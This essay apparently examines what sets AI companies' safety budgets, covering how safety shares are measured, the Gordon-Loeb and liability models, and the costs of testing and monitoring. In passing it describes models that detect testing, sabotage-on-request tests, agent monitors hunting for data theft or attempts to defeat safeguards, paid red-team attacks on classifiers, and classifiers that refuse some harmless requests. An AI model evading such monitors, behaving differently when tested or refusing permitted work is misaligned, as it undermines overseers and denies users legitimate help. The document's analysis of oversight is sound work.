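# What Determines How Much AI Companies Spend on Safety

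## What counts as safety effort, and how it is measured

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems use most of their limited money, staff and computing power to make those systems more capable and to serve customers. They use some of it to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot could give a sick user dangerous advice, or a coding agent (a program that writes and runs software on its own) could wipe a customer's files. Safety effort is the money, staff time and computing power that a firm puts into evaluation, monitoring and oversight to reduce such harm. Capability spending is what the firm spends to make its AI systems able to do more.

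Two firms can sell chatbots that most customers could not tell apart, yet one may spend several times as much as the other on preventing harm. The bigger spender may have more conscientious managers, more to lose from an accident, or lower costs for the same work. It may also face customers who insist on safety, weaker competition, or stronger legal pressure. Comparing these explanations requires knowing which firm spends more, which is hard to measure.

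### Evaluation, monitoring and oversight

Evaluation is testing a system for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, usually before release. Testers might ask a new chatbot several thousand questions about poisons and count the answers that would help a poisoner.

In monitoring, people or software watch a system in use to catch harmful behaviour. For example, a small, cheap model might scan every conversation with a chatbot and flag those in which a user seems to be planning suicide.

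Oversight consists of the people and procedures with authority to stop, correct or withhold a system. An engineer who must approve a coding agent's changes before they reach a live payment system exercises oversight, and so does an executive who can postpone a release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count something as oversight of AI research and development (R&D) only if it includes both understanding of the process and informed control over it. An engineer who approves code without being able to follow it may appear to have control but does not meet this definition.

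Firms need monitoring as well as evaluation because tests happen in artificial conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. But the report defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system after it goes into operation, including checks that the servers are still running. A company's spending on monitoring can therefore include a good deal of ordinary quality control, and only the part aimed at preventing harm counts as safety effort.

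### One-off costs, running costs and waiting

A firm pays for a test campaign once per model, and the cost is roughly the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use the model. A monitor that scans each conversation costs more as usage grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests cost $2 million and the monitor costs a tenth of a cent per conversation. The monitor would cost $10,000 for 10 million conversations and $10 million for 10 billion. Monitoring therefore replaces testing as the larger expense as a small firm grows into a very large one.

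Delay is also a cost, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released, and a competitor may release one first. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened the security of its research systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). A safety budget can easily leave out a delay like this because there is no invoice for it.

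A similar division goes back to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay that the researcher Jan Leike wrote in the early days of ChatGPT. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and an "alignment tax" is the extra money, time or lost performance that this work involves. Leike separated development taxes (researchers, computing power, payments to people who rate answers) from time-to-deployment taxes (delays before release) and performance taxes (losses of usefulness). He proposed measuring a performance tax by how much extra inference (running a trained model to answer requests) the safer model needs to match the less safe one, which expresses the loss of quality as an added cost on every use. If the safer model catches up only by answering every question twice and keeping the better attempt, the tax is 100 percent.

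These costs can change over time. Leike guessed that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, did not depend on the model's size. The training steps took his team about nine months for GPT-3, but about three months once the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect that saving to last, since more capable models would eventually need new methods.

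### When a profit-seeking firm stops

The marginal return on safety work is what a firm gains from the next dollar it spends on it. This is usually lower than the average return, because early work catches the crude faults. Suppose the first million dollars of testing saves a firm $5 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, the second saves $2 million, the third $1 million and the fourth $300,000. A firm that cares only about profit adds safety work until the next dollar saves it only a dollar, so it would spend the first three million but not the fourth.

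At the stopping point, the firm has spent $3 million on safety to save $8 million. Its managers can truthfully say that safety pays for itself and still turn down the safety team's next proposal, because spending a fourth million would make the product safer but lose the firm $700,000.

The dollars in this rule may exceed the price on the invoice, because what a resource really costs the firm is its opportunity cost, or what it would have earned in its best other use. For AI companies the most important resource is often compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that splits its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so that a unit spent on safety research serves no customer and advances no new model. That is a simplification, but it fits what companies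 report. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a financial filing that Gan cites, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When a company is short of chips, safety work therefore costs it more than rental prices suggest. If an hour on a chip costs $2 to rent but a customer would have paid $5 for it, using that hour for safety testing costs the firm $5.

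A bigger problem is that the firm counts only its own losses. Suppose the fourth million would also have prevented $3 million of fraud against people who never used the product. That $1 million would then prevent $3.3 million in total losses, but the firm still wouldn't spend it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts. Rao and colleagues record that participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that AI makers have too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to other people. Some founders and employees worry about it anyway, and a firm they run may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify.

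### One company, many safety shares

A safety share is safety effort divided by a stated total. It can be used to compare large and small companies, but it depends heavily on which total is used and what each company counts as safety effort.

A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees, 500 of them researchers. Sixty employees work on safety full-time, of whom 40 are researchers and 20 review flagged conversations and write policies. The company spends $4 billion a year, including $3 billion on compute and $800 million on staff, with the same average cost per person in every team. Half the compute serves customers and half goes to research. Safety research uses 3 percent of all compute, and monitoring customer conversations uses another 5 percent. Outside testers cost $16 million.

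| Safety effort | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 safety staff | 2,000 employees | 3% |
| 40 safety researchers | 500 researchers | 8% |
| Compute for safety research | All compute | 3% |
| Compute for safety research | Research compute | 6% |
| Compute for safety research and monitors | All compute | 8% |
| $280 million on safety staff, compute and outside testers | $4 billion total spending | 7% |
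| $106 million on safety researchers and their compute | $1.7 billion on all researchers and research compute | about 6% |

Every row is accurate, so the company's press office can truthfully say 8 percent and a critic can truthfully say 3 percent. Dividing all 60 safety staff by the 500 researchers would give 12 percent, which is wrong because 20 of the 60 are not researchers.

Growth can also reduce safety research's share of total compute without any cut to safety research. If the company doubles the compute it uses for customers and leaves research unchanged, safety research falls from 3 percent of all compute to 2 percent, but it is still 6 percent of research compute.

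The choice of denominator also makes a large difference at real companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so measuring safety work against all compute instead of R&D compute would roughly halve its share. In 2024 more of the compute went to R&D, so no fixed conversion works from year to year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic put safety work at about 6 percent of its R&D compute, not of all its compute, for one week of July 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute that it covers, but The Next Web notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute that is.

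Choosing among staff, compute and money as measures of safety effort is difficult. Headcount is the easiest to obtain, since personnel departments keep records and outsiders can search professional networking sites. A careful count uses full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. But headcount misses automated work, such as a monitor that scans a billion conversations without any staff. Compute includes that work but leaves out the judgement of the person who decides how to respond when the monitor flags something. Compute does appeal to outsiders as a measure they may be able to verify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI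 development*, quotes the company's view that compute is among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Staff and compute can in principle be added together in dollars, but public accounts are often not detailed enough. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staff costs from other spending at Anthropic. The amount of computation a dollar buys also varies. Experiments leave chips idle between runs and after failed jobs, so Epoch AI warns that research may perform fewer calculations per dollar than a final training run. Because safety research consists largely of experiments, its share of compute spending could well exceed its share of calculations.

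People outside the companies have tried counting publications instead, as in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). Readers commented that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. This objection looks decisive, because a count of papers then leaves out much of the total research against which safety work is compared.

### Work that makes a product both safer and more useful

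All of these shares depend on separating safety work from everything else, and a lot of work is hard to classify. InstructGPT is the classic example. OpenAI trained it with human feedback so that it would do what people wanted, which was alignment work by any ordinary description. It was also a much better product. In the comparisons that *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* cites, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The cost of that training could be counted as either safety effort or capability spending.

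This ambiguity lets companies overstate their safety efforts. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, with the models' general abilities. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the compute used in training. A company could therefore improve on such a test just by building a more capable model, then present the gain as progress on safety. The paper proposes reserving the word "safety" for research goals that can be separated from general capability in the data.

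More recent proposals draw the line for a different purpose, to slow AI development by limiting the compute that goes into capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no classification will be perfect and prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities. This is sensible if the worry is that companies will relabel capability research. But it is a harsh measure of safety effort, because a firm gets no credit for safety work that customers also like. The non-capability category also includes more than safety work, since Westover and Sheffield would allow some narrow product development to count.

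Suppose the invented company uses a further 4 percent of its compute to train its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the safety share of research compute stays at 6 percent, but if the company counts that training as safety work, the share is 14 percent.

### Effort is an input

Even a perfectly measured safety share would not show how safe a product is. Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company needs, the oversight it could carry out with its people and tools, and the oversight it actually achieves. Staff and software increase the oversight a company could carry out, but it may still skip reviews to save time or money. The need for oversight can also grow. A firm that lets its coding agent change live systems without approval needs more oversight than one whose chatbot only suggests recipes, and it might be more dangerous even with twice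 the safety share.

Efficiency gains make the comparison even harder. If engineers run the same monitor on half the compute, the firm's measured safety effort falls, although its customers are no worse protected.

Some metrics come closer to measuring results. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage a simulated project and recording how often the company's safeguards catch it, or tracking how many defects turn up in AI-written code under different levels of human review. Both metrics are imperfect, because a model that sabotages on request may not behave like one that does so unprompted, and defect counts include only the defects that someone finds.

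Spending figures will probably remain easier to get than these, which makes spending targets tempting. Participants in the NIST workshops brought up Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A company told to devote a tenth of its compute to safety could comply without making any user safer, by running redundant monitors on harmless conversations or by reclassifying its instruction training as safety work.

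## How expected losses and liability set a firm's safety budget

A profit-seeking firm deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know what a failure would cost it and how much each additional dollar would reduce the chance of one. The best-known model that combines the two comes from a cybersecurity paper, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, in which Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They note that the model could also apply to other assets, and the same reasoning works for an AI company deciding how much to spend on preventing accidents.

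### The Gordon–Loeb model

Vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. Gordon and Loeb define the potential loss, L, as the cost of a breach to the firm multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. S(z, v) is the probability that an attack still succeeds after the firm spends an extra z on security.

Without extra spending, the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z reduces the expected loss to S(z, v)L, so the firm's net gain is

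[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and it chooses the z that makes this figure largest. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar of spending lowers the probability of a breach, that each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. If any spending is worthwhile, the best z is then the point where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

Getting an actual budget out of the model requires a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb tried two:

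S = v/(αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. If α is 1 per $1 million and β is 1, then under the first formula spending $1 million halves the probability of a breach, $2 million cuts it to a third of its starting value, and $3 million to a quarter. Under the second formula, with the same α and a starting probability of 50 percent, each additional $1 million halves the remaining probability.

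Under the second formula, in one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical cases with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. This is because information that is already well protected needs little more protection, while protecting badly exposed information costs too much. By the same logic, a company might give up on a safeguard that users can break within minutes and spend its money on one that mostly works.

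### What happens when the firm bears a tenth of the loss

Suppose an AI company is about to release a product that has a 50 percent chance of causing a $100 million failure, and the company would have to pay for the whole loss. The first formula applies, with β equal to 1 and α equal to 1 per $1 million. These figures are invented.

The expected loss without safety work is 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million. If the company spends z million dollars, the expected loss falls to $50/(z + 1) million. One more dollar then saves 50/(z + 1)² dollars. The company stops spending when that saving equals one dollar, so (z + 1)² = 50, which gives z + 1 = 7.07 and z = 6.07. It spends $6.07 million, and the probability of failure falls to 0.5/7.07, or about 7 percent.

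Now suppose the company bears only 10 percent of the loss and other people bear the rest. Its potential loss is $10 million, and its expected loss before any safety spending is $5 million. The company stops spending when (z + 1)² = 5, so z + 1 = 2.24 and z = 1.24. It spends $1.24 million, and the probability of failure is 0.5/2.24, or about 22 percent. Compared with a company that bears the whole loss, it spends $4.8 million less on safety, and the total expected harm is $15.3 million higher.

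| Borne share | Safety spending | Chance of failure | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.07m | 7% | $7.1m | $13.1m |
| 50% | $4.00m | 10% | $10.0m | $14.0m |
| 10% | $1.24m | 22% | $22.4m | $23.6m |
| 2% | $0 | 50% | $50.0m | $50.0m |

In this example, halving the borne share (the fraction of the total harm that the firm itself pays for) from 100 to 50 percent does little damage, because the firm cuts its least productive safety spending. The damage is much greater at low shares. At 2 percent, even the first dollar of safety work saves the firm only a dollar, so it has no reason to start.

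These results depend on the formula. With the second formula and the same constants, a company that bears the whole loss spends $5.1 million and reduces the chance of failure to 1.4 percent, while one that bears a tenth of the loss spends $1.8 million and leaves the chance at 14 percent. Bearing less of the loss still leads to less safety, but the risk now rises tenfold instead of threefold.

The model also assumes that a firm can buy safety in small amounts. Suppose the company must spend $2 million on a monitoring system before any of its other safety spending has an effect. If it bears the whole loss, it pays the $2 million, because safety work reduces its total costs from $50 million to about $15 million. But a company that bears a tenth of the loss gains only $1.5 million from safety work before paying for the system, so it spends nothing and the chance of failure stays at 50 percent.

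### The 37 percent bound

Gordon and Loeb's most famous result is that, for both of their formulas, the best z is never more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. A firm should therefore never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without extra protection. The best budget is often far below this ceiling. With the first formula and β equal to 1, spending never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, and the company that bears its whole loss spends 12 percent.

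The bound had been proved only for those two formulas until the mathematicians Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge independently extended it to every log-convex breach function, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). A breach function is log-convex if each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller percentage. In *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), Lelarge motivates this condition with a firm that can buy many independent protections. An attacker must get past all of them, so their effects multiply, and a sensible firm buys the best value first.

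In Lelarge's proof, let r be the firm's best spending divided by the expected loss that remains afterwards. At that level of spending, one more dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. Because expected loss is a log-convex function of spending, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a percentage of the loss that remained at the time. Compounding these reductions over all the dollars spent shows that the original expected loss was at least e^r times the remaining loss. The spending is r times the remaining loss, so it is at most r/e^r of the original loss. That fraction is largest when r is 1, where it equals 1/e.

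Other functions break the bound. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, points out that they depart considerably from the original assumptions. One of them uses an S-shaped curve, on which the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Willemson wanted a counterexample that kept to Gordon and Loeb's rules. He started from

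S = v(1 − z/b)^k

where b is the sum that removes the risk completely. When k is just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss. He then explained how to change the far end of the curve so that it meets all of the original conditions without changing the answer. If he dropped one technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, k could be close to 1 and the best spending could approach 100 percent.

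When k is close to 1, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left. If a firm has an expected loss of $50 million and could eliminate the risk for $45 million, it would spend nearly all of the $45 million. Some safety work might be like this. If a coding agent uses 20 tools that can delete customers' files, and each is equally likely to cause an accident, rewriting the twentieth tool prevents as much harm as rewriting the first.

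There is little evidence about which curve is realistic, even in cybersecurity. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* discusses a Japanese study of email viruses, which found that Gordon and Loeb's second formula fitted better than their first. But the study compared only those two, so another formula might have fitted better still. The 37 percent figure is therefore a weak basis for an AI company's safety budget unless the company knows something about the shape of its own curve.

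Even where the bound holds, it applies only to the losses the firm counts. A company that bears a tenth of a $50 million expected loss will spend at most $1.84 million, less than 4 percent of the expected harm to everyone. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) accounts for these externalities and concludes that firms need additional incentives to invest as much as would be best for society.

### What fixes the borne share

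A failure costs a firm money directly, through repairs, refunds and lost customers. The firm may also be liable, or legally required to pay, for harm to others. Suppose a $100 million failure costs an AI company $5 million directly and other people $95 million, and those people recover a tenth of their losses in court. The failure then costs the company $14.5 million in all, so under the first formula it spends $1.7 million on safety. If victims could recover all their losses, it would spend $6.07 million.

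One limit on liability is what the firm owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, and would lose no more if the harm were twice as large. In the formulation of Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, such a party chooses the level of care x that minimises

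x + p(x) × (its assets or the harm, whichever is smaller)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Take a firm with $10 million of assets whose product could cause $100 million of harm. It minimises z + [0.5/(z + 1)] × 10, in millions of dollars, which is exactly what the company that bears a tenth of the loss minimises. So it too spends $1.24 million and leaves a 22 percent chance of failure, even if the law makes it liable for every dollar of harm and every victim sues successfully.

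This calculation leaves out that victims can't claim money the firm has already spent on safety. As Shavell notes, this makes precautions effectively cheaper for the firm. The effect is small here, and including it raises spending to $1.35 million and lowers the chance of failure to 21 percent.

Limited assets distort other decisions too. The firm loses $10 million whether the failure causes $100 million of harm or $1 billion, so it gains nothing by making a failure less severe unless it can bring the harm below $10 million. It may also release a product that it should withhold. Suppose the product would earn $8 million before safety costs and liability. The firm releases it because its safety spending and expected liability come to $3.5 million, although even with the best possible level of care, the product would cost society $13.1 million in safety work and expected harm. Shavell's example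 is a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The analysis so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell showed that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees them from liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely. Suppose courts set proper care at $6.07 million in the example. A firm with $10 million of assets would still be careless, because that costs it $3.5 million on average, less than proper care would. But once a firm has more than $25 million, proper care is cheaper, and it spends the full $6.07 million. Under strict liability, a firm with $25 million would spend only $2.5 million. The advantage of negligence depends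 on courts being able to determine proper care, which will be harder for a new kind of AI system than for a car's brakes.

A large company can also put a risky product into a small subsidiary, or sell its AI model to a start-up that has almost no assets. Shavell argues that extending liability to other parties, such as a parent company, reduces risk if they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A model provider often has much more money than a downstream firm that builds on its model, but its control over how the model is used varies. It can refuse to answer dangerous requests, but it may not know that the firm has connected the model to a hospital's prescription system.

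### Harm that nobody can trace

A rich firm, too, can have a low borne share if its victims do not sue or cannot prove their case. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) includes the chance of escaping suit among four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. For example, someone who loses $300 to a fraudster will rarely hire a lawyer. In a survey of accident law, Shavell counts legal fees, litigants' time and the running of the courts among the costs of liability. These costs can easily exceed the damages when the loss is small.

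The harder obstacle is often causation, because a victim normally has to show that the firm's conduct caused the harm. If a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing email, the victim may never learn which one, or whether the criminal would have written an equally good email without it. When a coding agent introduces a flaw and an attacker exploits it a year later, the agent's maker can blame the programmer who approved the code, the customer who never updated it or the attacker.

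These obstacles add to the effect of limited assets. If a firm with $50 million causes $100 million of harm and victims have a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to pay $10 million after a failure. It therefore spends $1.24 million on safety, the same as the firm with $10 million that always loses in court. Larger damages in the cases victims win could otherwise make up for the cases they lose or never bring, but they don't help here because the firm already loses everything it has whenever it loses a case.

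Shavell's other considerations are how much the firm and the regulator each know about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually know more about their own products, which favours liability because the law can make them pay for harm and leave them to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Regulation works better where harm is widespread or more than the firm could pay for, as with many health and environmental hazards. Both approaches seem difficult to apply to AI products. Regulation is difficult because regulators know much less about the products than their makers do, and liability is difficult because some of the harms are hard to trace or could bankrupt the company.

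In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and liability deters less when victims might not sue or firms might not be able to pay. By contrast, in a Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a regulator can correct underspending on security either by shifting losses from clients to firms or by setting a minimum level of investment. Firms in this model spend too little partly because clients cannot observe the spending. However, if a firm with $10 million were liable for $100 million of harm, only the minimum would help, because the firm could not cover the losses shifted to it.

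### Insurance can help or hurt

Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could pay for harm that they cannot. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. For the AI company with $10 million of assets, the share is 90%. In Shavell's model, an injurer that cares only about average outcomes never buys insurance against harm larger than its assets. A risk-averse injurer, which will pay extra for certainty, buys it only if its assets are above some threshold.

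Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. The effect on safety then depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the AI company must buy cover for the full $100 million, and the insurer can observe its safety work and charges exactly the expected cost of claims. Every percentage point of risk adds $1 million to the premium, so the company spends $6.07 million on safety and pays a premium of $7.07 million. The total, $13.14 million, is more than the $10 million it owns, so it has to leave the market unless it can borrow the difference. That is a good result if the product is worth less than it costs society, but Shavell warns that an insurance requirement can also exclude those whose activity is worth more than the harm it causes. The best amount of required cover may therefore be less than the full harm.

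If the insurer cannot observe the safety work, the premium stays the same however careful the company is. A fully insured company then spends nothing on safety, and the chance of failure goes back to 50 percent, compared with 22 percent if it had no insurance. Shavell expects insurers to do well where they can cheaply verify a safety device and badly where safety depends on behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An AI insurer could probably check that a company has installed a monitor, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff take the alerts seriously.

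### Catastrophes without loss data

The model is least useful for very large and very rare losses. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend it for catastrophes or for protecting national assets, and they acknowledge that there is no simple way to determine the probabilities. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an imaginary appliance maker assigns each of its databases a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of a breach. Rough guesses like these may be good enough for common accidents, because the firm can correct them as accidents happen.

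A company gets no such correction for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose an AI company thinks its model might cause $100 billion of harm, and that it would have to pay for all of it. With the same constants, the first formula justifies spending $2.2 million on prevention if the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, $9 million if it is one in 1,000, and $30.6 million if it is one in 100. Sensible people could disagree by that much about the probability, and the company would also be guessing at α, since nobody has seen how much a million dollars reduces the risk. More elaborate models, such as the one in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), represent the pattern of attacks more realistically but can't supply the missing data.

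If the company is worth $10 billion, it would bear at most a tenth of the harm, and its best spending at a one-in-1,000 chance falls from $9 million to $2.2 million. The assumption that firms care only about average outcomes is least plausible for losses that could ruin them, and Gordon and Loeb observe that a risk-averse firm would spend more than their model recommends. But owners fear only the losses they could bear themselves, so their risk aversion doesn't make up for the other $90 billion of harm.

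A firm can lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Shavell points out that an injurer takes more care if the gains from its activity would also be available to pay victims. A young AI company with little cash but excellent prospects therefore has more reason to avoid a disaster than its bank balance suggests. A company that expects to run out of money next year has less reason to be careful and may be tempted to release a risky product that could save it.

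### Managers who want more than profit

The managers who set a firm's safety budget may have interests that differ from the firm's. Gordon and Loeb left out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of security, which can push spending either way. Suppose the company bears the whole loss, but the manager in charge ignores half of the possible failures because he expects to have left before they come to light. The company then spends as if it bore only half the loss, $4 million instead of $6.07 million. Shavell suggests that criminal penalties can influence people who would take too little care if only their assets were at stake, though he adds that these penalties are costly for society to impose.

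A company spends more on safety when its managers care about harm to outsiders. Suppose the company bears $10 million of a $100 million loss, but its managers treat each dollar of harm to outsiders as if it cost the company 20 cents. They act as though a failure would cost the company $10 million plus a fifth of $90 million, or $28 million. They spend $2.7 million on safety, more than twice what they would spend if they counted only the company's own loss, and the chance of failure falls from 22 to 13 percent.

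The theory is hard to test because an outsider who sees a company spend $2.7 million on safety cannot tell whether its managers have a conscience or care only about profit and expect to pay 28 percent of the damage. The outsider can tell which is true only when the share the company expects to pay changes and the managers stay the same, for example after a court ruling that makes it easier for victims to prove causation.

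## What testing, monitoring and delay cost an AI company

A safety budget depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and therefore on the price of safety work. AI companies publish few prices, but the available ones show that some safety work has become very cheap while other work remains expensive.

### Testing a model before release

The cheapest tests are lists of questions. Stanford's HELM, a large 2022 set of them, cost between $85 and $10,926 for each commercial model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Tests of agents usually cost more because each item is a long job instead of a single answer. Running nine models through nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and one run costs about $9,500. These benchmarks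 measure useful abilities, but their prices are a reasonable guide to the cost of testing for dangerous ones, because an agent that tries to break into a simulated bank also works through a long job.

Testing an agent once isn't enough to show that it's reliable. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent's score can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it has to succeed eight times in a row. A coding agent that usually leaves customers' files alone could likewise delete them on the eighth attempt. Running each test eight times would raise the average cost of the nine benchmarks to about $36,000 per model and the cost of PaperBench to $76,000.

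Tests that need people add wages to a company's costs. The research group METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, and the experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost up to $57,000. A trial of whether a chatbot helps beginners with dangerous biology, in which half the participants get the chatbot, could easily cost more. If a company paid 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each of laboratory exercises, their pay alone would come to $200,000.

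Companies also invite outsiders to attack their products. NeuronFeed reports that in one test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past one of Anthropic's safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000 for success. At $100 an hour, that work would cost more than $300,000. A company that pays only for successful attacks may spend much less, but the amount depends on how weak its product is.

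Faults also become more expensive to find as a product improves. Testers of a later Anthropic safeguard made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. At the same hourly rate, finding it cost $170,000.

The repeated benchmarks, the biology trial and the outside attackers would together cost about $600,000. This table spreads that sum over the requests a model answers before its successor replaces it, assuming each request earns one cent.

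| Requests answered | Testing cost per request | Testing cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 cents | 6,000% |
| 1 billion | 0.06 cents | 6% |
| 100 billion | 0.0006 cents | 0.06% |

A start-up with a million requests could not afford this campaign. It can rely on tests by the company that supplies its model, but those tests don't cover the instructions and tools that the start-up adds. The largest companies can easily afford the campaign, which costs around 1 percent as much as training a leading model. Hugging Face puts that training cost at $50 million to $100 million. Testing unfinished versions as well adds to the cost, and for small models, testing every saved version can cost more than the training did.

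### Monitoring a model in use

Companies report the overhead of monitoring as the extra compute it uses, as a percentage of the compute they monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitor at roughly 20 percent, though this varies substantially between kinds of work. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a security incident and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

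The monitor covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. It also covers all other tool use by Astra. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

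*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitor. The company therefore has to cover the cost of the compute itself, which could be large. ITPro reports that some OpenAI researchers each use $7,000 worth of AI tokens a day. If the monitor covered all of that work and added 20 percent to its cost, OpenAI would spend an extra $1,400 a day per researcher.

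Anthropic has published overheads for a different kind of monitor, classifier models that scan conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of the first version, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised compute costs by 23.7 percent and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

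That increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. At the same rate, a service that receives a billion harmless requests would refuse 3.8 million more of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, acknowledges that the earlier system's compute cost and refusals "limited the deployment viability".

The next version adds only about 1 percent to compute costs, and it wrongly refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests in a month of real use. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe first checks every exchange, which adds almost no cost because it reuses calculations that Claude makes anyway. It flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to United Nations University, and only those go on to a more expensive check. If that check added 20 percent to the cost of an exchange, it would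 add 1.1 percent overall.

OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent are for different monitoring tasks, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is better at monitoring. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's monitor has to follow agents through long jobs and determine whether an unusual command is a break-in or a legitimate repair.

Staff time can be a small part of the cost if software filters the alerts well. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. Reviewing those alerts at an hour each would be little more than one full-time job. If people spent two minutes reviewing every exchange flagged by a probe like Anthropic's, monitoring 10 million exchanges would take more than 18,000 hours of staff time.

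### What an overhead does to the margin

A company that earns $100 from customers and spends $50 on inference to serve them has a margin of $50. A monitor that adds 20 percent to inference spending costs $10 and reduces the margin to $40, while one that adds 1 percent costs 50 cents and leaves $49.50. Anthropic's first classifiers, which had a 23.7 percent overhead, would reduce the margin to $38.15. If wrong refusals also lost the company the revenue from another 0.38 percent of requests, that would cost only 38 cents, so they matter mainly if they drive customers away for good.

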